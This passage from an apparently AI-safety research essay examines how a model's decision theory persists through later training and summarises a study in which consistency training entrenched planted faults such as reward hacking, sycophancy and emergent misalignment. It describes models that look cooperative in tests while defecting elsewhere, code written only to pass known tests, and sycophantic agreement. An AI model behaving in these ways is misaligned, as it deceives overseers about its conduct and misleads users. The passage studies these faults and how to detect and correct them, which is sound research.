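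Carlsmith also thinks humans do not need to solve decision theory now, or even know what procedure would solve it. They do need AI systems that are both able and disposed to extend human concepts to new situations in ways humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do this and is more worried about whether they will be disposed to.

Delegating to a model is safer if the model could recover from a bad starting point. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% chance that it is possible to build AI systems that get important moral questions right. One reason for doubt is that careful reflection may only make a system's views more consistent, without correcting a mistaken starting point.

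An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has a reason to change itself so that it will cooperate with copies made later, because the change will affect how those copies behave. It has no such reason to cooperate with a copy that already exists beyond its influence. Reflecting by CDT's own standards would therefore lead the agent to cooperate with the later copies but not with the existing one. Critics of CDT will regard that failure to cooperate as an error the agent can't see, while defenders of CDT will see nothing to correct.

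Bentham's Bulldog favours a plan by Carl Shulman to train several superintelligent systems with different approaches to reasoning, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on philosophical questions. The plan may not work well for decision theory, because causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same choice in most checkable problems. Researchers could measure which systems earn more in Newcomb's problem, but causal decision theorists deny that earning more there shows that a choice is rational.

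Another possibility is to instil a commitment along with a way of revising it. An "updateless" agent chooses a policy in advance and keeps to it even if later information makes another policy look better. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that a race to make commitments could push early AI systems into such a policy before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities. In their version of updatelessness, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility revises its starting beliefs and uses them to re-evaluate its policy. If developers tried to train this into a model, later training might seldom exercise the willingness to revise, so it could fade while the original commitment survived.

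### Three cases

The value of a disposition's survival depends on whether the disposition is sound, whether later training exercises it, and whether the developers know which situations trigger it.

Suppose developers have good reason to teach a model to cooperate with its copies, then train it in simulated markets where each copy keeps its own profit. The training exercises the disposition at every step, so dormancy does not protect it. But the developers know the relevant situation, so they can add games that reward the copies' joint total. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, cooperating costs a copy one point under individual scoring and gains it one point under joint scoring. If a share m of the games use joint scoring and the model cooperates equally often in both kinds, the average advantage of cooperating is

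m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

so more than half of the games would need joint scoring to stop cooperation from declining.

A model that can distinguish games with joint scoring from games where its copies have separate interests will probably learn to cooperate in the first kind and defect in the second. The games would then have the same effect as the contrasting examples used to plant backdoors. The model would look cooperative in tests with joint scoring, even though it defected in the other games.

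The second case is a policy for predictor problems that never occur in training. Suppose a model refuses to pay blackmailers because its developers expect blackmailers to predict this and leave it alone. The model loses 10 if it pays and 100 if a blackmailer carries out a threat. A share r of blackmailers make no predictions, threaten everyone and punish every refusal, while the rest threaten only those who would pay. A model that pays loses 10 per blackmailer, and one that refuses loses 100r on average, so refusing is better only if r is below 10%.

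If the developers believed r was 2% but it was really 30%, refusing would lose 30 per blackmailer instead of 2. Training on code and recipes would be just as likely to preserve the policy. Ordinary use would also be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because if such a threat arises once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. For the same reason, it would be hard to notice if a good policy had been lost, for instance because training in a new style had suppressed it.

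In the third case, developers have come to reject a disposition they instilled, and they know how to elicit it. Suppose they taught a model to follow CDT, changed their minds, and now have a set of negotiations in which it reliably defects against copies of itself. They can train on those negotiations. Correction with a known trigger has worked well against backdoors, provided that developers check whether they have only masked the behaviour. The disposition's survival is then mostly an inconvenience, unless the company's inertia prevents the correction.

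A decision theory is harder to correct than a backdoor with a fixed tag, because the known negotiations are only a sample of the situations where it matters. A model might learn to cooperate in those negotiations and still defect elsewhere, and developers who tested it only on similar negotiations would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. To detect this, they would need to keep some kinds of situation out of the corrective training and use them only for testing.

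### Training that strengthens a trait without aiming to

Later training can also strengthen a disposition that nobody meant to affect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that make a model's answers agree across samples, wordings or formats. These methods are attractive because they use the model's own outputs and need few human labels.

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, made 108 model organisms from seven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned each to show one of four faults, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. In five of the seven methods they tested, the model generated its own training answers, for example by picking the attempt it was most confident in out of three, or by revising a draft. The other two trained the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading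 cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its answers or its internal activations.

| Planted fault | Example | Share of runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers outside the subject of the training data | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Writing code that only passes the known tests | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance | 50% |
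| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer in arithmetic | 25% |

Matching internal activations reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and increased sycophancy by about 19. Consistency training also affected behaviour that had not been planted. The average score on a standard test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

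Selecting which answers to train on could strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers does this if faulty answers tend to score higher. For example, if 40% of a model's answers are faulty and these always score above the sound ones, the highest-scoring of three is faulty 78% of the time. But scores and faults were only weakly related in most of their comparisons, so selection cannot explain most of the changes. For reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer often worked as well as choosing among several.

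Selection seems to matter more for sycophancy. When the researchers trained models on their own most likely answers without any scoring or selection, sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points. It rose by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised a draft. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is reinforced because it is coherent, meaning that the model gives much the same praise and agreement each time, whereas its ways of cheating vary widely.

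The increase in sycophancy came mainly from models without prior instruction training. Among the Llama models compared, it averaged 19.8 points in the base versions and was close to zero in the versions already trained as assistants. The faults were also planted, and the models' own training answers often displayed them, so the study is about traits that were active during training, not dormant ones. It still shows that a trait can grow stronger even when the only stated goal of training is agreement.

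No one has run the same experiment on a decision theory. Before its RL, Kimi's rate of cooperation with its copies varied greatly between prompts, so its disposition was less coherent than the planted sycophancy. Suppose trainers asked such a model each question three times and trained it on the majority choice. If it cooperated on a prompt 80% of the time, the majority choice would be to cooperate about 90% of the time. If it cooperated 30% of the time, that figure would be about 22%. Repeated rounds would make the model's choices on each prompt more uniform, regardless of which choice was right.

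Consistency training could make a bad disposition harder to change. Uniform defection is stable under RL against copies, so consistency training followed by competitive RL could entrench defection on the prompts where the model already tended to defect. Cooperation would be less stable, because competitive RL strongly reinforces even rare defections.

### Testing, mixing and keeping the means to change

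Africa and Mani recommend looking for faults both before and after consistency training. Developers could do the same for decision theory at every training stage, using DTBench to test a model's verdicts and games against real copies of the model to test its choices. These tests can reveal that a disposition has changed, but they can't prevent the change. The games would also need many samples to detect rare defections. If a model defects 1% of the time, developers need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one defection. If it defects once in 10,000 answers, they need about 30,000.

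Keeping examples of the disposition in later training data might help it last. De la Fuente and Conmy found that earlier training on documents and mixing in a model's own outputs each seemed to help a philosophical outlook last. The source of the added examples can matter. In one of Africa and Mani's reward-hacking experiments, replacing some of the faulty model's training answers with answers from an ordinary model of the same size reduced the fault further, but answers from a larger, stronger model made the training less effective. It is unknown how many examples a decision theory would need, or whether examples about puzzles would protect choices in negotiations.

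If the developers are wrong, mixing in examples keeps the model practising the mistake. The method is best suited to dispositions that developers have good reason to trust and that later training would otherwise distort, such as cooperation with copies before competitive RL. If a policy rests on uncertain facts about blackmailers, repeated practice could make it harder to change later.

When the right answer is in doubt, it is safer to keep the ability to correct the model. Forethought recommends preparing "transition infrastructure" for behaviours that a company may need to change quickly, including alternative specs, fine-tuning data, RL environments, tests, and trial models for internal use. For decision theory, developers could store descriptions of situations separately from the recommended choices, so that they could write new answers if their views changed. They could also keep a copy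 of the original model as a baseline. None of this would protect a sound disposition from accidental damage, so developers would still need to test for it.

No one has published a comparison of these responses for decision theories. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* proposes an exercise that could begin to provide one. One team would build more realistic multi-agent training that pushes models towards CDT, and another would try to counteract it, for example with inoculation prompts. If the second team started with a model deliberately trained to follow a decision theory that its developers had since rejected, the exercise could also test how easily developers can reverse such training.
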